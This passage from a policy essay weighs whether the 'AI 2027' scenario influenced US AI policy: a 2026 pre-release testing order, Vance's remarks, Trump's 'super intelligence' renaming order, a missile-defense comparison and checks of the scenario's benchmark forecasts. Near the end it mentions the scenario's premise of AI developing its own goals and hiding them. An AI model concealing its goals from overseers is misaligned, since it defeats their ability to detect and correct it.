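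Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shows its new model to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute in February 2027, while keeping it from the public. The scenario and the order could both have drawn on existing practice, because the institute was a real agency that had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test their models before release.

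Officials also had a more immediate reason to act. Platformer reported that a new frontier model (one of the most capable yet built) had led the administration to reconsider its view that fears about AI were exaggerated. In July, Axios wrote that the administration had "just" come around to the idea of AI safety. Officials who have seen what a real model can do don't need a story to persuade them to act, though a story may affect what they look for.

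| Test | *AI 2027* and Vance's views | *AI 2027* and the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the decision-maker | Yes, by his own account | It reached Vance, but he did not sign the order |
| Came before the decision | Yes, after his Paris speech and before his interview | Yes, by 14 months |
| Offered something new | Perhaps a detailed account of losing control, but not the race with China | Very little |
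| Left a document showing the link | A transcript shows that he read it, not what he did about it | Only drafts or staff memos could show this |
| Changed the outcome | Possibly, his tone | Doubtful, given the new model and the earlier testing agreements |

The scenario's clearest influence was on what officials discussed. Vance had read it, so Douthat could ask him about a pause and get a serious answer, much as a film had prompted Reagan's question to General Vessey. Vessey took that question to experts and came back with an answer, but nothing Vance told Douthat indicates that he had asked his own staff to find out whether a pause was possible.

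### "Super intelligence"

On September 21, 2026, Trump dismissed the warnings in a Truth Social post, which Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that the people who had once predicted death from global warming were now saying that "robots are going to attack us," and called this "more of a Hoax" than climate change. He said he would not "stifle Growth," but that the Justice Department and other agencies would "rein things in if we have to."

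By then, technology executives were among those warning that AI could threaten humanity. Trump responded to the scenario in which robots attack people, which is the easiest to ridicule. Defenders of autonomous weapons in Geneva had used images from films in the same way.

The next day Trump gave the technology a new name. *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told the General Assembly that "artificial" made it sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence," and the first won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. On September 29 he signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order directing executive agencies to use "Super Intelligence," or "SI," in letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

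Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" (SI) has little legal effect. It defines SI as whatever federal law already defines as AI, and it exempts existing rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Only Congress can change the wording of a statute. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the old one.

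Agencies have mostly complied, but inconsistently. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that introduces a program as its main effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. Six of 12 research projects in an Energy Department announcement still had "AI" in their descriptions. Trump has called people who use the old term "the enemy." Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence." Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would do the same except when it meant a model at or near superintelligence.

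Opponents chose the mocking name "Star Wars" and the president complained about it, but this time the president chose a flattering name and opponents are keeping the dull one. The new name also creates a practical problem for people who want to regulate the most dangerous systems, because its legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people. A program that scores loan applications would therefore count as Super Intelligence, while AI companies use "superintelligence" for something far beyond human ability. If the official usage spreads, a senator who proposes to ban superintelligence will have to explain that the ban does not cover programs like the loan scorer.

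The name could also work against Trump. Kokotajlo and others who want to slow AI down have used "superintelligence" for years to describe what they fear, and an official document that announces its arrival may alarm some readers. Trump said in December that it "might be too super" sometimes and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that."

### How AI differs from missile defense

Only a government could have ordered SDI, so anyone who wanted to influence it had to persuade officials or the voters who chose them. Private companies build AI, so a scenario could change what happens by influencing an engineer, an executive or an investor, even if no official ever reads it. Lifland believes that *AI 2027* has brought people into AI safety work and given them a clearer idea of the danger. The team also gave a talk at OpenAI. Marcus thinks the scenario helps AI companies instead, because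 a story about imminent superintelligence works as marketing for the firms that say they are building it. Both effects are possible, and someone looking only at government archives would miss them.

Heinlein was an outsider to missile defense, but Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had worked at OpenAI and seen how it planned for the future. He is therefore more likely to be able to tell an official something new, but he may also share the company's assumptions. The critic who thought the scenario was about China made this point too. Someone who leaves OpenAI over safety may still hold its other beliefs, including that the company with the most computing power wins.

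Finally, anyone can check dated forecasts about AI, whereas nobody could fully test Reagan's shield without a nuclear war. The AI Futures Project predicted that AI agents in mid-2025 would score 65 percent on a public test of ordinary computer tasks and 85 percent on a public programming test. A reader who checked that August found scores of about 60 percent on the first and between 68 and 75 percent on the second, depending on the software used with the model. Progress was therefore somewhat slower than forecast, at least at first.

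Test scores are much weaker evidence of whether AI will have its own goals and hide them, which the scenario's worse ending depends on. A forecaster can therefore be right about the speed of progress and wrong about the danger. Warnings can also make their own forecasts inaccurate. If a government read the scenario and slowed development, the predicted dates would be too early. For the next few months, though, readers can compare the scenario with the news. In it, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model in February 2027, and the team considers its forecast nowhere near robust after April 2027.
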